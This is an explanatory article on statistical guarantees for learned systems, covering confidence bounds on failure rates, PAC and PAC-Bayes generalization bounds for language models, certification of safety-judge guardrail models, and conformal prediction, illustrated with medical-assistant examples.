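# High-Probability and Distributional Guarantees for the Behavior of Learned Systems

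## What does it mean to guarantee behavior with high probability?

A high-probability guarantee is a statistical bound on how often a system fails. The standard form is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε, where δ and ε are small numbers such as 5 percent and 0.1 percent. The confidence interval it relies on dates from 1934, and by the 1990s surgeons were urging colleagues to apply the simplest version to operations in which nothing had yet gone wrong. Researchers now apply it to learned systems, which are programs whose behavior comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer.

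### The parts of a guarantee

An assistant that answers medical questions, for example, is built around a trained model, a mathematical function with a very large number of internal settings. Training adjusts those settings until the function's outputs fit the examples well enough. The developer then freezes the settings, and the model becomes a fixed procedure for turning a question into an answer.

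The reference distribution is the probability distribution over inputs that the guarantee refers to. For the assistant, it might be the questions visitors type into one hospital's website, each weighted by how often it comes up. Testers can rarely write such a distribution down, but they only need to sample from it, for instance by picking questions at random from the site's log.

A harm judge then decides whether each answer counts as a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calls this judge a safety oracle and treats it as a black box that returns 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. The judge can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

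In medicine, it matters a good deal whether the judge looks for wrongly withheld care as well as dangerous advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a comparison of language models with physicians, counts both wrongly recommending care and wrongly withholding it as harm, and scores needless escalation separately. Withholding may be the bigger worry, based on *First, do NOHARM* (2025), in which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had 29 physicians rate the possible actions in 100 cases from real consultations between doctors. More than 80 percent of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which a judge that only scanned for dangerous advice would have missed.

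The failure probability, p, is the chance that the assistant fails on one case from the reference distribution. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing.

### Average-case, high-probability and worst-case guarantees

An average-case guarantee bounds the mean loss, where loss is a number that increases with harm. Suppose a panel scores the loss of each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1,000 (fatal), and two assistants each answer 1,000 questions. One scores 1 on every question because its answers are slightly vague. The other scores 0 on 999 questions and 1,000 on the remaining one. Both have a mean loss of 1, so any bound on the mean that holds for one also holds for the other.

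A high-probability guarantee bounds the fraction of cases that fail. If a failure is any score of 500 or more, the vague assistant has a failure probability of zero and the other has one of 0.1 percent. When the only possible losses are 0 and 1, the mean loss is the failure probability, so the two kinds of guarantee coincide. But the bound allows the failures to be concentrated in one kind of case. If one question in a thousand concerns a particular pair of drugs, an assistant that gets all of those questions wrong can still meet a 0.1 percent limit, so the limit does not protect patients who take both drugs.

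A worst-case guarantee would protect them because it covers every allowed input, so even an odd or hostile question could not get a fatal answer. Engineers have made progress in proving such guarantees for simpler neural networks by analyzing their internals. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for specifying tests of language models, explains why this approach does not carry over to those models. The methods do not scale, their bounds become very loose, and outsiders cannot access the parameters of the leading commercial models. The paper also treats isolated failures as inevitable in so large a space of inputs, and calls statistical certification the strongest guarantee attainable in real deployments. That is a judgment about present methods and the record of successful attacks, and nobody has proved it as a theorem.

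### What ε and δ refer to

In the procedure that Chaudhary and colleagues describe, the tester draws N questions independently from the reference distribution, counts the desirable answers, and uses that count and N to compute an interval for the true probability of a desirable answer. The true failure probability p is fixed but unknown, and only the draw varies. An unlucky tester may miss the questions that the assistant gets wrong and then compute a bound on p that is too low. The chance of such a draw is at most δ.

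ε concerns the cases that users will bring once the test is over. It is a rate, and a low rate can still mean many failures. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, put the number of people who use ChatGPT for health questions at over 40 million a day. If each of them asked one question, a failure probability of 0.1 percent would come to 40,000 bad answers daily.

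Neither number is the probability that this particular assistant is safe. For example, if 1,000 assistants each have a true failure probability of 0.11 percent and each takes its own test of 3,000 questions, about 37 of them will finish without a failure. The formula derived below gives each of those 37 a 95 percent upper bound of 0.10 percent, which is false. The procedure still meets its 95 percent guarantee, because it gave a false bound in fewer than 5 percent of the tests. But someone who looks only at the clean results would be wrong to believe that each bound has a 95 percent chance of being true.

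*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this error among 25 common misreadings. The 95 percent is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if every assumption held. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the confusion to timing, since the tester knows the procedure's success rate before seeing the data, but the theory assigns no probability to the particular interval computed from them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found the mistake widespread even among people with long experience.

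A probability for this particular assistant requires a prior distribution, which specifies how likely each value of p was before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for building the prior from all the available information, because deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. This argument is persuasive for a decision-maker who has good background data, but weaker for a certificate that outsiders must trust, because the developer has the most information and also the most to gain from an optimistic prior.

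### Probably approximately correct

Machine-learning researchers usually trace the pairing of ε with δ to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), whose framework was later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The paper calls a class of concepts learnable if an efficient algorithm, given examples, has probability at least 1 − 1/h of finding a rule that errs on at most a fraction 1/h of the distribution. This must hold for every concept in the class and every distribution of the examples. Valiant used h for both bounds but remarked that two parameters would be more precise. Those two are now ε, which bounds the error, and δ, which bounds the probability of failure.

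He illustrates this with an urn that holds marbles of S different kinds in unknown proportions. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) random draws are enough, with high probability, to see the kinds that make up nearly all of the urn's contents. For ten kinds and h = 100, after about 2,920 draws there is a more than 99 percent probability that the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1 percent of the urn. In the term "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the 99 percent and "approximately" to the 1 percent.

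Many authors now use the term PAC more narrowly. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, call a bound PAC when it comes only from sampling a finished model's outputs to one prompt and counting the harmful ones. This procedure involves no learning. Its δ limits the chance of an unrepresentative test sample, whereas Valiant's parameter limited the chance of unrepresentative training examples. The bound applies to one model rather than to every model an algorithm might learn. The tester needs no theory of how training produced the model, which is a large advantage with language models because no adequate theory exists for them.

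### From clean trials to a bound

The simplest certificate comes from a test without failures. If the failure probability is p, a single case passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 questions and a p of 0.01 percent, that is 74 percent, so a clean test would be no surprise. For a p of 0.2 percent it is about a quarter of one percent. The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test has fallen to exactly δ:

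(1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and therefore p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With n = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.0998 percent. If the true p were any higher, a test with no failures would have had less than a 5 percent chance.

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and apply it to keyhole surgery. None of the published series they collected reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, because some of the series were small.

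Raising confidence takes fewer additional trials than lowering ε. With ε fixed at 0.1 percent, raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent increases the number of failure-free trials needed from 2,995 to 6,905. Lowering ε tenfold takes ten times as many trials, which makes plain testing impractical for very rare failures.

Most real tests turn up some failures, and for these the usual tool is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its upper limit, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines it, is the largest failure rate consistent with the failures observed. For k failures in n trials, with k smaller than n, it is the value u that solves

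Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is u, and C(n, i) counts the ways to pick which i trials fail. With k = 0 only the term (1 − u)ⁿ remains, which is the zero-failure bound again. No general closed formula exists, but u is a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and standard software computes it at once. For 3,000 medical questions at 95 percent confidence:

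| Failures observed | Observed rate | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |
| 87 | 2.90% | 3.46% |

The last row has the error rate of the best system Wu and colleagues tested, so assistants of that kind are still far from an error-free run of 3,000, at least on cases as hard as the ones in that study.

When a test has only just enough inputs to certify a success rate, a single failure can prevent certification. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests models on very long inputs and aims for a 99 percent success rate. If there are no failures, 299 inputs are just enough to certify that rate. One failure in 299 reduces the lower bound on the success rate to 98.4 percent, and a tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 inputs.

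Many evaluation reports instead use the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that when a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as if the true rate were known exactly. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They also consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide and prefer the approximate Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. That advice is sensible for an ordinary benchmark, but their main simulations average over accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. A safety certificate has to hold for accuracies near 100 percent, whatever the true p is, so the extra width of the exact Clopper-Pearson interval seems justified there.

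Software often reports a two-sided interval, which reserves half of δ for a lower limit. A test with no failures has no lower limit to estimate, so the reported "95 percent" interval actually has 97.5 percent confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the interval's upper end is 0.12 percent, compared with 0.10 percent for a one-sided 95 percent limit.

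### The conditions

All of these calculations rest on five conditions.

- The model is fixed. A developer who retrains it or rewrites its standing instructions has a new model with an unknown p.
- The reference distribution is fixed. Testing on doctors' questions and then opening the service to patients changes it.
- The cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): the tester draws each one separately from the same distribution. Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent cases.
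- The harm judge is correct. A judge that overlooks harmful answers lowers the failure count, and the bound with it.
- Nobody used the test set to choose the model. Publishing the best of many versions, by its score on the test set, selects for luck as well as quality.

Small changes can break the first condition. Temperature, for example, controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to a single prompt, they saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Errors can also exceed their limit when the distribution changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds for five small models on one question set, with a 20 percent limit on errors, and then applied those thresholds to another set. All five models exceeded the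 limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points.

Whether trials are independent depends on what the tester counts as a case. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the other 100. If a system passed every item, counting 1,100 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.27 percent on its failure rate, while counting 100 would give 3 percent. The 3 percent bound is the cautious one, and Wu and colleagues accordingly compute their error bars with a method that accounts for clusters of related items. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* handles the same problem by counting each whole input as one case. Each input contains about 43,700 events, whose errors may depend on one another, and an input passes only if the model reads every event correctly.

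The binomial formulas above assume i.i.d. cases, but some methods need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. One such method is conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible answers. Questions drawn at random from a finite archive without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

In medicine, the hardest condition to meet is probably that the judge be correct. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had graded the same AI answer against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of them. Most of those criteria concern general quality, and disagreement was concentrated on middling answers. In Wu and colleagues' study, concordance among specialists was 95.5 percent on clearly appropriate and clearly inappropriate actions, which is a reason to define failure as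 severe harm and leave out borderline answers. Language models used in place of physicians can disagree too. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' scores agreed hardly better than chance, although each model was consistent with itself. If a judge misses half of all harmful answers and raises no false alarms, a certificate that bounds flagged answers at 0.1 percent bounds harmful ones only at 0.2 percent.

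Keeping the test set out of model selection takes discipline and extra data. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) splits its examples into three parts, one for generating candidate prompts, one for choosing a prompt and certifying it, and one held out for the final evaluation. Choosing and certifying on the same part requires a correction, the simplest of which is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and 3,000 trials without a failure, this raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate from 0.10 to 0.20 percent. Training examples do not count as trials, because the model has adapted to them. A guarantee based on training data needs other methods, such as PAC-Bayes bounds.

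## Can a bound be computed from the data a model was trained on?

A bound can be computed from the training data, but the error rate on that data needs a correction. In the tests described so far, the developer fixes the model before anyone draws the test cases. A training procedure instead picks a model because it does well on cases already drawn, so some of that success may be luck. The more models the procedure can choose from, the larger the effect of luck can be.

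*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) shows how misleading training error can be. Dziugaite and Roy trained a neural network to sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The network reproduced 99.3 percent of the training labels but was wrong on 50.8 percent of new images, which is no better than guessing.

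### Counting models

Suppose training picks one of M models that the developer listed in advance, and that model makes no errors on n training cases. A single model whose failure probability exceeds ε passes all n cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The union bound, a basic rule of probability, says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. So the chance that any model with a failure probability above ε passes all the cases is at most M·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

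ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.03 percent for a single model and 0.17 percent for one chosen from a million. The bound holds for all M models at once, so it applies regardless of how the model was chosen during training.

### Counting bits

The models do not need equal shares of δ. The developer can give each one its own share, as long as the shares add up to no more than δ and do not depend on the data. A convenient way to set them is to write each model down as a string of k bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−k) over all the strings is at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Each model can therefore have a share of δ·2^(−k), and the bound for an error-free model becomes

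ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With the same n and δ, a model that takes 80 bits to describe has a failure probability of at most 0.58 percent. The raw weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take 128 billion bits, and the formula gives a bound of about 8.9 million. That bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. With 10,000 cases, the bound stays below 1 only for descriptions of up to about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

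Eighty bits can be enough for a large model because the description only has to cover what training changed. If the developer starts from an existing model that does not depend on the n cases, that model adds no bits to the description.

Most models make some training errors, and for these a standard version of the bound is

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For an 80-bit adaptation with a training error of 10 percent, this formula gives a bound of 15.4 percent. The 5.4 points added to the training error are about nine times the whole bound for a model with no training errors. A sharper formula lowers the bound to about 13.6 percent.

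### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning from single models to probability distributions over models. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a distribution P, called the prior. After training, the developer chooses another distribution Q, called the posterior, and the system draws a model from Q each time it runs. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) over models drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that were improbable under P. In the form that Dziugaite and Roy use, the following holds with confidence 1 − δ for every Q at once:

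kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1).

The kl on the left is the same divergence, applied to two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the two error rates. An upper bound on it limits how far the true error rate can be above the training error rate.

If Q puts all its probability on one model, and that model had a prior probability of 2^(−k), then KL(Q‖P) is k ln 2, the same penalty as before. A more spread-out Q can have a smaller penalty. When a network works about as well after small random changes to its weights, the developer does not have to specify the weights precisely, so the divergence falls.

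If a PAC-Bayes prior does not depend on the training cases, choosing it poorly makes the bound looser but never invalid. An over-optimistic Bayesian prior on a failure rate, by contrast, can make the resulting bound invalid.

### From vacuous bounds to language models

Older theory measured a class of models by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, this number is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. The networks in Dziugaite and Roy's study were trained on 55,000 images, while the best known upper bounds on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million. The experiment with random labels shows why a correction based only on the network's design could not work, since a network of the same design had a test error of 1.8 percent when trained on the correct labels.

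Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the use of PAC-Bayes for small networks to Langford and Caruana in 2002, and credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. Dziugaite and Roy took a trained network, centered a Gaussian distribution on its weights, and adjusted that distribution to minimize the bound. For one network with 471,000 parameters, the distribution's divergence from the prior was about 7,400 bits. The bounds on test error ranged from 16 to 22 percent across network designs, compared with about 3 percent from held-out data. For the network trained on random labels, the bound was above 1, as it should be, since random labels can't be predicted.

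Language models were harder to bound because they are much larger and the words in a document depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one case and trained a version of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 in which only a small set of numbers could vary. They bounded its error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) at 96.4 percent, compared with 99.99 percent for random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but this version often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary GPT-2 remained vacuous.

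Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. Their dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the bound can still be informative for a model whose description takes many billions of bits. With weights rounded to 2 bits each, the error bound for Meta's LLaMA2 was 47.5 percent at 7 billion parameters and 58.3 percent at 70 billion. The larger model's bound is higher because its description is ten times as long, which raises the penalty from roughly 6 to 20 percentage points. These bounds are also narrower, covering a fresh draw of the next token after contexts that already occur in the dataset but not after new contexts.

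Rounded weights take more bits to store in a larger model, however little it has learned. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid this by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training texts from a known random seed, a teacher model selects the ones the student trains on, and the code records only the selections, which are enough to rerun the training and recover the student. The selections take few bits when the two models already agree, and the total comes to about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This gives the tightest bounds so far for billion-parameter language models. The bounds also improve with scale, a trend Finzi and colleagues had already reported in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

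A bound on next-token prediction is still far from a bound on harmful answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) comes closer by bounding how often a 4-billion-parameter model solves tasks such as math and programming problems. Only the final model's description counts in the bound, so Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a large adaptation without restriction and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny adaptation kept 84 to 97 percent of the large one's accuracy. The certified accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy in all four domains.

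### Certifying a safety judge

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply these methods to harm judges in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They used five guardrail models, which classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They adapted each model to four benchmarks that define unsafe content differently.

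LoRA, the usual way to adapt a model with little compute, adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. On the largest benchmark, BeaverTails, LoRA adaptations took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and LoRA's bounds were vacuous on every benchmark. Lamb and colleagues therefore used a method that can adjust a whole layer through one trainable number. At 2 bits per number, the 32 layers of the larger Llama Guard take 64 bits. Each layer also needed a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded number back, which brought the total to 576 bits. Sharing one scale across all the layers cut the total to 80. The certificates also include a few bits for extras such as the random seed and the choice among settings.

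The table gives the range across the five models, at 95 percent confidence. The LoRA column shows the versions with the lowest test error, which makes LoRA look slightly better than it is.

| Benchmark | Training cases | Test error, LoRA | Test error, compact adaptation | Certified bound, compact adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
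| Aegis | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

On BeaverTails the bounds are within 2 percentage points of the measured error, which is tight for bounds computed from training data. On Egida the gap is about 20 points. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from compression as generally slight, but it is sometimes large. For example, compression raised the smaller Llama Guard's error on Aegis from 12 to 28 percent.

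Even the best of these certificates bounds the judge's error rate at 16.9 percent, which is too loose to support a strict guarantee about the system being judged. A system's failure probability is at most the rate at which the judge flags its outputs plus the judge's error rate, so the bound on failure probability would be 16.9 percent even if the judge flagged nothing.

The certificate covers one fixed distribution of prompts and responses. It no longer holds if the developer changes the model that writes the responses, its sampling settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) or the mix of user prompts. The BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small, old model, so the certificate does not apply to a judge that monitors a current model. Egida's responses came from ten models, and its certificate covers the mixture but none of the ten separately. A certificate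 covers hostile prompts only if they were part of the distribution from the start. Renewing a certificate for an unchanged judge takes one pass over labeled cases from the new distribution.

The starting model must also be independent of the certification cases. Lamb and colleagues know of no overlap between the benchmarks and the guardrail models' original training data, but this is weak assurance because BeaverTails and the OpenAI set were public before either family of guardrail models was released. An overlap could also make a held-out test from the same benchmark misleading.

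### Training data or a held-out test?

A held-out test has no description penalty, but it uses fewer cases. For an error-free model, m held-out cases give a bound of about 3/m, while n training cases and an 80-bit description give about 58/n. A developer who can set aside more than about 5 percent of the data without making the model worse therefore gets a tighter bound from the held-out test.

The experimental results are roughly consistent with this. Lamb and colleagues found that held-out bounds became tighter than the training-data certificate once they set aside about 10 percent of the two small benchmarks, or 1 percent of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other. With less data held out, the training-data certificate was better by up to 27 points on Egida, though holding out 1 percent of Egida means using only eight cases.

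A held-out test can also certify the more accurate LoRA judges. On Egida's 196 test cases, the LoRA version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard made 17 errors. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper bound of about 15 percent on its error rate, even after dividing δ by six to allow for the choice among six LoRA versions. The certificate for the compact version of the same model is 36 percent. Adding the 196 cases to the training set would shrink the penalty in that certificate by only about a tenth.

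*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong et al., 2021) compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on simple one-dimensional tasks with, for example, 30 data points. Even when both the prior and the form of the bound were optimized, PAC-Bayes only matched a commonly used test-set bound, and the sharpest test-set bounds were still better. Very small datasets should favor PAC-Bayes most, because each example held out for testing noticeably reduces the data left for training.

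A held-out test is usually the better choice when the goal is the smallest valid bound and a tenth of the labels can be set aside. It also works for commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot see. A bound from training data is preferable when labels are too scarce to set any aside, or when a developer wants to compare many versions without overfitting to a reused test set, since choosing among 1,000 versions adds only 10 bits to the description length. It is also more useful for studying why models generalize, because a held-out bound is the same for a thousand-bit adaptation and a million-bit one that make the same number of errors.

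## How does conformal prediction guarantee an error rate?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, lets the user choose an acceptable error rate α in advance, whereas a held-out test measures the error rate of a finished system. The method meets the chosen rate by letting the system return several possible answers when one is not enough. It decides how many to return using calibration data, which are labeled cases kept out of training.

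Suppose a hospital wants a model to route each patient's question to one of 20 departments. The model gives every department a probability, but nobody knows how far to trust those numbers. In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the hospital collects n past questions with their right departments and takes three steps:

1. Score each calibration case by how badly the model did on it. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right department.
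2. Sort the scores and take the one with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new question, work out the score that each department would have if it were the right one. Return every department whose score is no higher than the threshold. These form the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every department that the model gives a probability of at least 15 percent. The set might contain only dermatology for a question about a rash, but four departments for a vague complaint of tiredness.

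### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α assumes only exchangeability. Adding the new question's score for its right department to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores. If all 100 cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the right department only if the new score is above the 90th smallest calibration score. The new score then ranks between 91st and 100th, which has a probability of 10 in 100.

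In general, coverage is at least k/(n + 1), where k is the rank from step 2. Because k is rounded up, this is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise coverage. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, so no threshold exists and the method has to return all 20 departments.

The proof does not depend on how good the model is, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be larger. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are pure noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough for valid coverage. Here that would be about 18 of the 20 departments, too many to be useful. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, in *Theoretical Foundations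 of Conformal Prediction*.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice, because next year's questions may differ from last year's. Weighted and online versions of conformal prediction relax this assumption.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 90 percent is an average over the new question and the draw of the calibration data. A hospital calibrates once and uses the same threshold for thousands of questions, so it cares about the coverage of that threshold.

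*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) analyzes the coverage given one calibration set. When the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the parameters are 90 and 10, which gives a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If 100 hospitals each calibrated on their own 99 questions, about 46 would have coverage below 90 percent, and about six below 85 percent.

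A larger calibration set reduces the spread. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1 percentage point, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many cases for most purposes. The hospital can also set a higher threshold. If it uses the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, coverage is at least 90 percent for about 97.5 percent of calibration sets. Vovk notes that the calculation is nearly the same as for a held-out test, and it uses the same binomial sum as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

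Plain conformal prediction uses a single number, α, to bound the probability of error over the random draw of both the calibration data and the new case. It therefore does not give a high-probability guarantee in the sense of ε and δ.

### From coverage to other losses

Harm often depends on how much of the answer a system misses. A program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, for example, can miss part of a polyp. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In the polyp example, the loss is the fraction of polyp pixels that the outline misses, and the program becomes more cautious by including pixels that the model scores as less likely to be polyp.

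For losses between 0 and 1, conformal risk control chooses the least cautious setting λ that satisfies

(n·R̂(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration data. The added 1 stands for the new case, as if it had the worst possible loss. The proof again relies on exchangeability, since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. When the loss is simply 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 10 percent, the average fraction of missed polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points.

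The guarantee depends on the requirement that caution never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that violates this requirement and whose expected value is almost as bad as possible, whatever α the user chose. This matters for agents, which are AI systems that take actions, because a more hesitant agent can do more damage by stopping halfway. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies calibration to how an agent chooses its actions and has to deal with this problem. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses it by splitting the original proof in two. One part shows that stability controls the risk, where stability roughly means that the chosen setting depends little on any single case. The other shows that a loss that never increases with caution is one way to get stability.

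*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) is an alternative that bounds the risk with a stated confidence. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the true average loss is above α. It uses the calibration data to compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing a loss this low if the hypothesis were true. It then keeps the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for testing many at once. With confidence 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a true average loss of at most α, so the user can choose freely among them. The loss need not fall as the settings become more cautious, but the data must be i.i.d.

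The two promises are easy to confuse because both mention a risk of at most α:

| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The loss on a new case, averaged over calibration sets, is at most α | For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the true average loss is at most α |
| If 100 hospitals each calibrate once | The average over hospitals is at most α, but about half may exceed it | On average, at most 100·δ hospitals exceed α |
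| Highest calibration loss allowed for n = 1,000, α = 10%, δ = 5% | 9.9% | 6.1% for one setting, 3.8% for one of 100 settings |

The p-values in the last row come from Hoeffding's inequality, and δ is divided by 100 because there are 100 settings. Sharper inequalities allow somewhat higher losses. A developer can also avoid the division by testing settings in an order chosen beforehand, usually from the most cautious to the least, and stopping at the first one that fails.

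A guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is reasonable for someone who recalibrates every week. If a developer calibrates a system once and then deploys it widely, the guarantee with a separate δ seems right for a safety certificate, although it is more conservative.

### Average patients and particular patients

Both promises are still marginal, which means that they average over all inputs. Conditional guarantees hold for each input or each group of inputs. The difference can be large. Suppose that 1,000 patients use the hospital's routing model, and 50 of them write in a language that the model handles badly:

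| Patients | Number | Right department in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in the main language | 950 | 875 | 92.1% |
| Writing in the other language | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90 percent guarantee holds even though half of the smaller group goes to the wrong place. More calibration data would not help, because the guarantee allows this outcome.

If the hospital knows about the group, it can calibrate on each language separately. The proof then applies within each group, as Vovk shows. But each group needs enough calibration cases of its own. With 50, the smaller group's coverage would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

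Ideally, coverage would be 90 percent for every input, whatever the distribution. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite sample when inputs vary continuously, as did Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. A method that predicts a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, would have to give infinitely long intervals. A method that picks from a list would have to include each label with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 20 departments and α = 0.1, the set would contain at least 18 on average, which is no better than using random scores.

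An input that never recurs has no calibration cases of its own. The right answers could follow a different pattern at exactly that input, and no finite sample could rule this out. The theorem makes an exception for inputs that have a positive probability of recurring, since a method could calibrate on exact repeats. Written questions technically fall under this exception, but paragraph-length questions almost never recur word for word.

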